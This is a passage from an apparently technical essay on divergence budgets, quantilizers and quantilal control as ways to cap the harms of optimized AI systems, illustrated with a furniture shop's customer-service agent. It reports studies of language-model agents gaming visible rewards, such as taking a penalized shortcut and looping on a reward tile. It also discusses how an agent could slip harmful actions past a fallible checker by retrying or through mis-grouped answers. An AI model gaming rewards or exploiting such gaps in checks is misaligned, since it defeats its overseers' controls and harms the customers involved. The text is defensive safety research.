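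Even when training keeps a KL term, the term may measure distance from something other than a trusted base. In *Target Policy Optimization*'s main experiments, the reference was the recent snapshot of the model that had generated the training data. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model found so far. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed base with "reference resets", which periodically replace the base with the latest policy, and finds that resets work better on its measures.

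After each replacement, the next stage's divergence is measured from a new reference. Ten stages that each allow 3 nats of maximum divergence therefore allow 30 nats in total. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so keeping it small at every stage doesn't limit the divergence from the original.

Some methods replace the KL term with clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. This ratio, too, is relative to the model that produced the latest data. Qi and colleagues criticize clipping because it strongly restricts a token's rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which moves hardly any probability, but may not restrict a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves a lot. They instead limit total variation, the amount of probability moved, and got more stable training.

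For a safety budget the preference is reversed, because the budget should catch a harmful act that becomes 100 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximize the flawed reward gain probability, even if the base is a perfect copy of a trusted human.

A penalty also differs from a budget because it discourages divergence without directly setting a maximum. For a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to P₀(text) · exp(reward/λ). If the reward lies between 0 and 1, no text can become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely, so the penalty implies a maximum divergence of 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, the strength used in *A Comedy of Estimators*, the maximum is 10 nats. At λ = 0.001, which *Target Policy Optimization* used on school maths problems, it is 1,000 nats, far too many to rule anything out. These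 figures are rough because training methods often rescale the reward and stop well before the best policy. A developer who wants to enforce a token budget therefore has to keep the original base and measure the finished model's total divergence from it.

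## Setting a budget over meanings

A budget over meanings is unaffected by a fixed style of wording, which used 41.6 nats of the token budget in the letter example. But the developer needs a tool to identify which texts have the same meaning, and any errors it makes carry over into the budget.

### Sampling, grouping and comparing

Nobody can list every wording of a meaning, so the developer works from samples. For a single prompt, the procedure is:

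1. Draw several hundred answers from the base model and as many from the optimized model.
2. Put all the answers into one pool and group them into meaning classes.
3. Count how many of each model's answers fall into each class.
4. Compute the chosen divergence from the two sets of frequencies.

The developer repeats this for other prompts, then averages the results for KL or takes the largest for maximum divergence. Grouping each model's answers separately would leave no reliable way to match the two models' classes. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which compares the answers of several models, pools the answers and groups them once so that all the models share one map from answers to classes. The data-processing inequality also requires a shared map.

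Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop for her money back because her sofa is two weeks late. The developer draws 300 answers from each model:

| Meaning class | Base | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a new delivery date | 210 | 150 |
| Offers a refund | 75 | 120 |
| Offers a voucher | 15 | 24 |
| Promises delivery tomorrow, which the shop cannot do | 0 | 6 |

The top three rows contribute about 0.06 nats of KL. The bottom row, which is the harm event, has no base frequency to divide by.

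Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced the usual grouping method in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. Two answers belong to the same class if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "We will refund you by Friday" entails "We will refund you", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two answers go in different classes. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing class. An answer joins a class if entailment holds in both directions, and starts a new class if it matches none.

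Another language model judges the entailment. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model trained for this task, and settled on GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The judge's input also includes the question, because an answer like "Paris" has no definite meaning without it.

Semantic entropy was meant to detect unreliable answers. A model that doesn't know something often gives a different wrong answer each time. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the class frequencies, so it is high when the sampled answers disagree in meaning and low when only the wording varies. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy over token sequences, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

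Enforcing a divergence budget requires comparing two models, whereas semantic entropy describes the spread of one model's answers. A system that gives every customer the same fraudulent account number has a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address models that are confidently wrong because of their training.

Two of their settings also need to change. They sampled with cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens, which would remove many rare harms from the sample. They also averaged log probabilities over the length of each answer so that long answers would not dominate the entropy. A budget needs the full probabilities because the harm cap depends on how often the system actually gives an answer.

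### How often the grouping is wrong

A grouping tool can split one meaning into several classes or merge several meanings into one class. Splitting is safe, but it makes the budget stricter than intended because some differences in wording then count as divergence. Merging is dangerous because the budget then doesn't count any shift between the merged meanings.

Entailment tools mostly split answers that could be grouped together. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the tool separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes answers that all correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details. The answers did not entail one another, so the measured entropy was close to its maximum. The remedy there was to extract a short answer from each response and group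 only the short answers. This would be risky for a safety budget because the harm may be in the added details.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that entailment grouping was 94% accurate on short answers, based on an audit in which a language model checked the classes and people reviewed its verdicts. Most of the errors were refusals that the method had split because they were worded differently. But *Anchor and Check* (2026), which used a small entailment model, audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8% were clearly wrong merges.

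*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested several kinds of tool on 1,000 pairs of answers each. A good tool would score near 1 in the top row and much lower in the others.

| Tool | Pairs of answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Same fact, very different lengths | 0.29 |
| General sentence encoder | Same text with the key fact changed | 0.91 |
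| Internal states of a language model | Contradictory, with the same ending | 0.87 |

A sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts on the same topic get similar lists. It therefore tends to merge "pay account 4417" with "pay account 4471", but a safety budget must treat them as different outcomes.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to focus on the fact a question asks for. When they added it to existing methods for detecting wrong answers, the methods improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. But they trained it on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That assumption is doubtful for a safety budget, because an answer can be correct about the fact and also contain a harmful sentence.

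Similarity judgements may also not be transitive. A judge may match "a refund by Friday" with "a refund soon", and "a refund soon" with "we will look into a refund", but not the first with the third. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which uses a language model as the judge, puts all answers linked by a chain of matches into one class. That suits its purpose of measuring diversity, but a single wrong match can merge two classes. Comparing each answer only with the first member of a class avoids chains, but makes the result depend on the order of the answers. A safer rule for a budget is to let an answer join a class only if it matches every member.

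Long texts are harder, since two letters can agree on some claims and differ on others. A letter with 20 independent yes-or-no claims has about a million possible meanings, too many to count by sampling. To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues broke the text into single claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. A developer could similarly choose in advance the questions that matter, such as which account a letter names, and set a budget on the answers to each. Separate budgets would miss harmful combinations of answers that are each common, such as promising a full refund and letting the customer keep the sofa.

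### Rare classes do not show up in samples

Even a perfect grouping tool does not solve the problem of the zero in the shop's table. If a class has base probability h, the chance that none of 300 samples falls in it is (1 − h)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when h is about 0.01. So when no base sample falls in a class, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 1%. In general, the bound is about 3/n for n samples, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million samples for each prompt, and the tool has to group them all.

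Two very different base probabilities for the false promise would both fit the zero:

| Base probability of the false promise | KL | Chi-squared | Maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 nats | 0.17 | 0.69 nats |
| One in a million | 0.26 nats | 400 | 9.9 nats |

KL changes little, so the sample gives the least information about the two divergences that protect best against rare harms. The uncertainty also loosens the harm cap that the developer can guarantee. Under a tenfold limit on every ratio, a harm with a base probability of one in a million is capped at one in 100,000, but a developer who knows only that the base probability is below 1% can guarantee a cap of only 10%.

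Published methods usually use far fewer samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the common choice of ten samples underestimates entropy on average because it misses classes. The paper corrects for this partly with the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates the total probability of unseen classes by dividing the number of classes seen exactly once by the number of samples. If three classes appear exactly once in 300 samples, the estimated probability of unseen classes is about 1%, but the estimate doesn't show whether any of those classes is harmful.

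There is a partial way around the limit if the developer can compute the probability of a given text under both models. For a class A, an identity gives the ratio from the optimized model's samples alone:

P₀(A)/P(A) = average of P₀(x)/P(x) over the optimized model's answers x in A.

It holds if the optimized model can produce every text in A that the base can. Suppose the base gives five of the six false promises a thousandth of the probability that the optimized model gives them, and the sixth a tenth. The average is 0.0175, so the class has become about 57 times as likely, or 4.0 nats. Without the sixth answer, the estimate would have been 6.9 nats. A single wording that is relatively likely under the base can therefore dominate the average. A sample will often miss such wordings, so the method tends to overestimate the divergence, which is safer than underestimating it. But the method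 only works for harms that appear in the optimized model's sample, and 300 samples can easily miss a harm that occurs once in a thousand answers.

### Distances instead of classes

Sharp classes require a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers counts as the same. The alternative is to define a distance between outcomes and count a change against the budget in proportion to how far it moves the probability, as the Wasserstein distance does. For each way of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, each amount moved is multiplied by the distance it travels, and the products are added up. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest of these totals.

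*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) used such a distance as a penalty in RLHF. In its motivating example, the base model calls a picture of a small cat "cat". A model that says "kitten" should count as closer to the base than one that says "table", but KL and similar divergences ignore the relation between the words.

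Their penalty replaces the KL term at each position in the text. It compares the two models' next-token distributions, measuring the distance between two tokens as the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the base model. Calculating this exactly over the whole vocabulary would be too slow, so they use a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance, consider only each token's 512 nearest neighbours, and keep the 128 most likely tokens from each model. Each training step then takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

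They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarize posts and hold helpful conversations. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the same model trained with an ordinary KL penalty. The table gives the share of comparisons that each alternative won.

| Penalty | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chi-squared | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| KL averaged under the base | 0.04 | 0.56 |
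| Alpha-divergence (α = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The Wasserstein penalty won on both tasks, but by less with other models. Its win rate was 0.56 with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations and 0.53 with Gemma-7B on summaries. Each main comparison used 50 examples, repeated five times, so 0.53 is hard to tell from an even result. During training, the Wasserstein penalty correlated closely with the KL penalty (0.92) and tended to be more lenient. The tests measured the quality of ordinary answers, and none involved a rare harm.

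The method also compares the meanings of individual tokens, not of whole answers. "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same, but the method penalizes the difference because they begin with unrelated tokens. Conversely, the penalty for changing one digit of an account number may be very small, because digits probably have similar embeddings.

A developer could instead apply a transport distance to whole answers, but it would not give the harm caps that limits on probability ratios give. Let W be the budget, and let d be the smallest distance between a harmful and a harmless answer. Raising the probability of harm from h to p means moving at least p − h across that gap, at a cost of at least d per unit, so

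p ≤ h + W/d.

The second term does not shrink when the harm is rare in the base. If the developer measures distance as one minus the similarity from a general sentence encoder, changing an answer's key fact moves it about 0.09, by Hoche and colleagues' average. A budget of 0.01 would then let the system move about 11% of its probability from correct answers to contradictory ones, even if the base never gives contradictory answers. A KL, chi-squared or maximum-divergence budget allows no probability on an outcome that the base never produces.

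### Dangerous answers in a safe class

The instructions for an electric recliner tell the customer to unplug the chair before opening the motor cover. A reply that reverses the two steps uses almost the same words as a correct one but could injure her. If the grouping tool puts both replies in one class, the outcome space no longer distinguishes them, and a system can always give the steps in the dangerous order without using any of its budget.

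Error rates from audits understate this risk because they are measured on the answers that models ordinarily give, while training selects answers for their reward. Suppose customers rate the reversed instructions higher because they are quicker to follow. A budget over meanings penalizes most dangerous replies, but not the ones that the tool puts in the safe class, so training favours those. This can happen even if the optimizer has no information about the tool, because it keeps whatever scores well. There seems to be no published test of a system trained against such a grouping tool, so the size of the effect is unknown.

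The developer can guard against the tool's errors by comparing amounts, account numbers, dates and the order of steps exactly, and using the tool only for the remaining text. When the tool's result is unclear, the developer should count the two outputs as different in meaning. The developer can also check the finished system with a different tool from the one used in training, though the two may share some errors.

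A second, looser budget over tokens would still count changes that a wrong merge hides from the budget over meanings. But if it is loose enough to allow harmless habits of style, it can also allow a swapped account number.

### Effects that the wording carries

Grouping by meaning assumes that the wording doesn't affect what happens next. This is usually close enough to true when a customer reads a letter, but it can fail when another model learns from the text.

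The best-known evidence is *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction. They then ask the student for its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training. Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher trained to behave badly in general could pass this behaviour on through numbers.

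A grouping tool might well put all those lists in one class, "some random numbers", and so find no divergence between this teacher and an ordinary one. An experiment by Gisler and colleagues is even closer to a meaning budget, because it held the meaning fixed. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal.

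The student's preference rose by 19 points for dolphins, 11 for eagles, and two or three each for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A further check rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases of unrelated sentences, so large changes in meaning probably don't explain the effect, although Gisler and colleagues can't rule out subtle ones.

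*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction given to the teacher shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, which affects both its opinions and, in ways specific to that model, its choice of numbers. On this account, a student that learns to reproduce the numbers learns the same shift and so picks up the opinions too.

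Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile in open models. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the student was tested with different instructions from those used in training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect with all parameters trained, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures.

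It was much weaker across models, though. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain was 35 points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% did, and the median gain was 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues worked with small models, mostly of 160 million parameters, so these figures may not hold for large ones.

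To find which part of the data carries the preference, they also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. A divergence over tokens would detect such a change in frequencies, but a tool that groups all the lists together discards it.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a token-level constraint as a remedy. They penalized the student's KL divergence from its own base model, averaged under the base model, starting with a strong penalty and gradually weakening it. On number sequences, the average rise in preference fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. On worked solutions to maths problems, it fell from 3.3 to 0.85, while the gain in maths accuracy fell only from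 23 points to 22. One of the five models, Llama-3-8B, lost 7 points of its gain. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning, worked less consistently.

Their penalty acts on the student, so it doesn't show that a token budget on the teacher would have been enough. The furniture shop has this problem only if it trains its next system on the present system's replies. In that case, a budget over meanings on the present system doesn't limit what the next one picks up from the wording, so the shop would also need to constrain the next system's training.

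## Setting a budget over actions and plan steps

If the furniture shop's system can operate the shop's software, its worst mistakes are wrong commands. For example, a refund to the wrong card loses the same amount of money whatever the accompanying letter says. A budget over actions compares how often the base and optimized systems issue each command. A budget over plan steps compares the steps the two systems plan, but not how they carry them out.

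### What counts as an action

A language-model agent operates software through tool calls. Each call names a tool, such as "refund", and gives its arguments, such as an order number, an amount, a card and a memo. For a budget, an action is a tool call with its arguments, after a program has removed differences that cannot affect what the software does, such as extra spaces or "£50" in place of "50.00 GBP". Two calls are the same action if they match exactly after this step, so a budget over actions often doesn't need the fallible judge that a budget over meanings needs.

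The developer still has to decide which arguments to keep. Suppose the clerk mistakenly pays double the price in one refund in 1,000, and pays to a card that isn't the customer's in one in 10,000. She also words the memo in one of eight equally likely ways. The table shows the divergence in nats for three systems: one that always uses the same memo, one that always pays double, and one that always pays to another card. Each system otherwise behaves like the clerk. KL and maximum divergence are equal in every cell.

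| What the action includes | Same memo | Double refund | Another card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool name and amount | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Tool name, amount and card | 0 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| The whole call | 2.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

Here the developer should leave out the memo and keep the rest, unless another AI system reads the memos and might act on them.

Some arguments refer to values that can change. "Pay the usual carrier" is the same call before and after someone changes the carrier's account number in the address book, so the program should replace the name with the current account number. Code is harder to compare. If an agent has a tool that runs any program, comparing only tool names hides the differences between programs, while exact comparison treats equivalent programs as different actions. The developer can compare what the code did, such as which files it changed,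 or give the agent narrower tools.

Measuring the probability of an action takes some work, because most agents write out their reasoning before acting and many lines of reasoning lead to the same action. The developer can estimate these probabilities by giving both models the same history, sampling a few hundred next actions from each and counting them. Rare actions will be missing from the counts, just as rare meanings were.

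That history should contain only earlier actions and their results. If it also includes a note in which the optimized system decided to send the money to the customer's brother, the base model will probably continue with that same refund, and the two models will appear to diverge little on the action. This comparison doesn't count the divergence that occurred when the system wrote the note.

### What counts as a plan step

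A plan step describes a subgoal that many sequences of actions can achieve, such as "find the sofa" or "compensate the customer". The description can be broad or narrow. "Deal with the complaint" covers almost anything the clerk might do, so a budget over such steps rules out very little. "Refund the full price to the original card" is so specific that it is nearly an action.

If the agent writes its steps freely, the developer needs a tool to group them by meaning, and that tool will make errors. A fixed menu of steps avoids this problem, but then the agent cannot plan steps that aren't on the menu.

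Budgeting over plan steps has the advantage of leaving room for new methods. The clerk finds a missing sofa by telephoning the warehouse. A system that looks up the sofa in the carrier's tracking service carries out the same step, finding the sofa, so it uses none of a plan budget, even if the clerk has never opened the tracking service.

### A plan budget leaves execution unlimited

The same freedom applies to harmful methods. Let z be a plan and a the sequence of actions that carries it out. The probability of both is P(z) · P(a given z), and the base's is P₀(z) · P₀(a given z). The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum of two parts, one for the plan and one for the actions given the plan. Averaging under the optimized system gives

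KL(plans and actions) = KL(plans) + E[ KL(actions given the plan) ],

where the average E runs over the plans that the optimized system makes. Maximum divergence follows a similar rule, except that the total can be smaller than the sum of the two maxima, because the largest ratio for a plan and the largest for its execution may belong to different plans.

A plan budget limits only the first term, the plan divergence. Suppose the clerk rebooks the delivery in 70% of cases and compensates the customer in 30%, and sends the money to the wrong card in 1 of every 1,000 compensations. A system that chooses each plan equally often as the clerk does, but always uses the wrong card, has a plan divergence of zero. The execution term is 0.3 × ln 1,000 = 2.1 nats, and the probability of harm rises from 0.0003 to 0.3. If the clerk had never used a wrong card, the execution term would be infinite and the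 plan divergence would still be zero.

Robotics researchers worked with this split before language-model agents existed. In *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019), Tirumala, Noh and colleagues gave both the trained policy and its default behaviour a layer of hidden high-level choices. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper from much the same group, states that the KL over actions alone is at most the KL between the high-level policies plus the expected KL between the low-level ones. This bound holds because looking only at the actions discards the high-level choice, and discarding information cannot increase a divergence.

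Tirumala and colleagues then let the policy and its base share one low-level controller, which turns high-level choices into joint movements. The execution term is then exactly zero, so the KL over high-level choices limits the KL over actions, which is the property a plan budget needs. They wanted simulated walkers to learn faster and reuse skills, so their experiments provide no evidence about rare harms.

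For the shop, the shared controller would be a fixed executor, a trusted model that receives plans from any system and issues the tool calls. If the executor has the clerk's error rate, even a system that compensates every customer uses the wrong card only once in 1,000 times. This works only if the system can influence the executor solely through the plan's class. Because the executor reads the plan's wording, a plan like "compensate the customer, on the card ending 4471" could steer it to a particular card, yet may fall in the same class as the ordinary plan. To prevent this, the developer can give the executor a standard wording for each class of plan, or set the plan budget over exact strings.

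A developer who wants the optimized system to carry out its own plans can check each action against the approved step. For "compensate the customer", a program might allow only vouchers up to £50 and refunds to the original card up to the price of the order. This prevents refunds to other cards, but it doesn't limit how often the system takes any permitted action. The system could send every customer the largest voucher, which the clerk gives once in 50 times. So the developer also needs an execution budget.

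If the check is a language model, it will make mistakes, and an agent allowed to retry can exploit them. If the check misses 1% of harmful calls, independently each time, an agent that retries after every refusal will need 100 attempts on average to get a harmful call through. Ending the task after two or three refusals removes most of this risk.

### How budgets accumulate over steps

In a task of twenty steps, the limit can apply to each step or to the whole sequence. A quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction q of the base distribution, makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution. If the system quantilizes once over complete plans with q = 0.5, a sequence can become at most 2 times as likely. If it quantilizes separately at each of the 20 steps, the factors multiply, and a sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

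A simple case shows what the system gains for the extra risk. At each of 20 steps, the clerk chooses between two actions with equal probability. One of them is better according to the system's utility function, which counts the better choices.

| Selection | Largest factor for any sequence | Average number of better choices |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 1 | 10 |
| Best half of complete plans | 2 | 11.8 |
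| Best 89% at every step | 10 | 11.2 |
| Best tenth of complete plans | 10 | 13.9 |
| Best thousandth of complete plans | 1,000 | 17.2 |
| Best half at every step | 1,048,576 | 20 |

With the same tenfold limit, selecting complete plans gains more than twice as much as spreading the limit evenly over the steps. A limit well below a factor of a million is also enough to get most of the benefit.

The danger of this multiplication depends on the kind of harm. If a fraud requires 20 steps, and the clerk would take each one half the time for innocent reasons, she would complete it by chance about once in a million cases, but a system that quantilizes at each step could complete it every time. Other harms consist of a single act, which the clerk might commit with probability at most one in a million at every step, whatever happened before. The same system can at most double that probability at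 each step, so the total over 20 steps is at most 0.00004. The condition "whatever happened before" matters because a system can use the early steps to reach a situation in which the clerk herself would often commit the act.

Quantilizing over complete plans is difficult when the task involves other people. The clerk's fifth step depends on how the customer answered the fourth, so nobody can draw complete plans from her distribution in advance without simulating the customer. The system also can't try a hundred plans on the real customer and keep the best. It can keep a running total of the log ratios of its actions, as with tokens, and stop departing from the base when the total reaches the limit. The probabilities of the customer's answers cancel out of the ratio, so the system can compute the total without simulating the customer. Small changes within each case can still add up to a slow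 drift over months.

The base must also take earlier steps into account. In one of Tirumala and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to visit targets in an order that depended on the previous two. A base model with memory learned how often each target followed the others, while one without memory visited all of them about equally often. If the shop's clerk refunds 10% of orders, a base without memory would give five refunds of the same order a probability of one in 100,000, though she would practically never do this. Making those refunds routine would then take only 11.5 nats.

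### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to many steps without the multiplying factors. She used a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a known reward, and later rewards count for less, by a factor λ per step.

The extension rests on an assumption about the unknown cost. Kosoy supposes that each state has some hidden penalty, never negative, and that penalties add up over time with the same discount as rewards. Under the base policy the discounted average penalty is at most 1. Nothing else is known about it, so the policy should do well against the worst penalty that fits these conditions. A quantilal policy maximizes

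average reward − η × worst-case average penalty,

where η sets how much the penalty matters.

Let Z(s), the policy's occupancy measure, be the discounted share of time it spends in state s, and let Z₀(s) be the same share for the base. The worst penalty falls entirely on the state where Z(s)/Z₀(s) is largest, and the policy's average penalty then equals that ratio. So the policy maximizes its reward minus η times the largest ratio, which penalizes maximum divergence over states.

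Suppose the shop's first decision settles which carrier it uses from then on, and ignore the time before the decision.

| Carrier | Base's share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90 | 0 |
| Express | 0.09 | 1 |
| Unlicensed | 0.01 | 2 |

At η = 0.1, the best policy uses the express carrier 90% of the time and the unlicensed one 10%. Both shares are ten times the base's, so this is an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. At η = 0.12, the best policy copies the base, and at η = 0.005 it always uses the unlicensed carrier. The best policy is therefore sensitive to η, and the theory doesn't determine what η should be.

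Kosoy proves that some quantilal policy needs no memory of earlier states, and that with a constant discount factor it doesn't need to know the time either. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it usually has to choose at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, a follow-up to the original post, gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem:

1. For every state and action, introduce an unknown φ(s, a), the discounted share of time that the policy spends in s and takes a there. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
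2. Require the shares to fit the model. The time spent in a state must equal what the starting distribution contributes plus the discounted flow from other states.
3. Set φ to zero for every state that the base never visits.
4. Introduce a value V and require, for every state s that the base visits, that V is at most the average reward minus η · Z(s)/Z₀(s), where Z(s) is the sum of φ(s, a) over actions.
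5. Find the shares that make V as large as possible. All the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast exact methods.
6. In each state, choose action a with probability φ(s, a)/Z(s).

The assumption that penalties add up state by state removes the multiplying factor. In the example with 20 choices, suppose the states record only the current step and whether the last choice was the better one. A policy that always makes the better choice visits no state more than twice as often as the clerk does, although it is a million times as likely to produce the full sequence of better choices. If the harm comes only from making all 20 of those choices in a row, no penalty on these states can represent it. Including the whole history in the state would fix this, but it would also bring back the factor of a million.

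Quantilal control also requires the probabilities of moving between states. It therefore suits problems where someone already has a reliable model, but a shop does not have one for its customers.

### Experiments, old and recent

Carey's 2019 experiments are still the main test of quantilizers over multi-step behaviour. In each of three simulated tasks, the reward measured something other than what the designers wanted.

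| Task | Demonstrations | Reward | What the reward maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey ranked complete episodes by their reward, kept the best fraction q, and trained a network to imitate those. The selection happens once per episode, so in principle no episode becomes more than 1/q times as likely. These quantilizers beat the reward maximizers in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01.

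Strictly, a quantilizer's guarantee doesn't apply to this system, because it covers only behaviour that the base sometimes produces. The human players could push each of the hopper's joints forward, push it back or leave it alone. The trained networks predicted a probability for each option, and the program applied the average. If players push forward 60% of the time and back 40%, the average is a gentle forward push of 0.2, which no player could have made. Tirumala and colleagues warn about the same kind of averaging with an agent that should go either left or right but would do neither if it took the average.

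There seems to be no published test of a quantilizer on a language-model agent's tool calls. The nearest recent work is *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which turns the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games, into text. The agent sees one reward, and a hidden score measures what the designers wanted.

Four models played without any training on the games. In one game, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut through a hazardous region only if a supervisor is present. All four models tended to take the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. In a boat race, the same model at one point stepped on and off a single reward tile instead of completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao also trained four Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward.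 That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

A budget measured from an untrained agent would not have prevented the shortcut, because that agent already takes it. So the base has to be a policy that people have reason to trust, such as one based on a record of careful players.

The experiments also included entropy regularization, a bonus for choosing less predictably, which did not solve the problem. Tirumala and colleagues explain that entropy regularization is the same as a KL penalty whose base picks every action with equal probability. That base doesn't reflect anyone's careful behaviour, so the result is little evidence against a budget measured from a trusted base.

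### What a good record can support

The strongest argument for a budget over actions is that nobody has to predict what the actions will lead to. Suppose the clerk has handled 30,000 complaints, and three ended in a serious loss. Her true rate is below 2.6 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If no sequence of actions in a case may be more than ten times as likely under the optimized system as under the clerk, the probability of a serious loss is at most 0.26%. This holds even if nobody knows which actions caused the three losses, because the clerk's record already includes the real consequences of her actions. A flawed model of the world can make the system's choices worse, but it cannot raise this cap.

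The argument depends on four conditions. The same actions must have the same effects whoever takes them, which fails if thieves learn that the system always accepts a particular excuse. The record must be long enough for slow harms to appear. The actions must be defined in enough detail that the system cannot pick the harmful members of a class. The limit must cover a whole case instead of each step.

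Records provide the weakest evidence about the rarest harms. If none of the 30,000 cases ended in a catastrophe, the clerk's true rate could still be one in 10,000, and the tenfold limit would then allow a rate of up to one in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for a lost sofa, but not for a disaster the shop could never recover from.

An agent can also have a clean record by accident. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, an agent passes if it doesn't resist being switched off. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored very well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an item to collect and walked into it. Its record would be weak evidence of how it would act in a game where the tile looked different.

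The main objection is that the budget restricts harmless new methods as much as harmful ones. If the clerk telephones the depot once in 1,000 cases and refunds the wrong card just as rarely, making either routine takes 6.9 nats. If she has never used the carrier's tracking service, every finite budget rules it out. For a task that the base almost never accomplishes, such as finding a new treatment for a disease, a budget tight enough to exclude strange behaviour also excludes success. Tirumala and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in learning, where a base that allows everything gives no guidance and one that fits a single task too closely doesn't transfer to others.

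Defenders can reply that this limitation comes with not relying on predictions, and that the base can grow. Suppose the shop tries the tracking service under supervision and then adds it to the base with a weight of 10%. A tenfold limit would then let the system use it in every case. But even if 300 supervised trials went without a serious loss, the service's true rate of loss could still be 1%, and the cap for a system that may always use it would be at least as high. Lowering that figure to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a serious loss.

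## Setting a budget over the states a policy reaches

Some harms build up from many small choices, each of which a per-action limit may allow. Suppose the furniture shop has two carriers, and the clerk assigns each delivery to one of them at random with equal probability. The optimized system picks the first carrier with probability 0.6. The KL divergence for a single delivery is only 0.020 nats. Over 1,000 deliveries, though, the system gives the first carrier about 600. The clerk would give it about 500, with a standard deviation of 15.8, so the system's count is about 6.3 standard deviations above the clerk's mean. If the second carrier goes out of business when it gets 420 deliveries or fewer, the probability that it does so rises from about one in four million under the clerk to about 91% under the system.

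The action divergence adds up to 20 nats over the 1,000 deliveries, so a total budget could have caught the change, as it can for tokens. But a total over actions also counts differences that cancel out. Compare a system that strictly alternates between the carriers:

| System | Per delivery | Total over actions | Over the final count |
|---|---|---|---|
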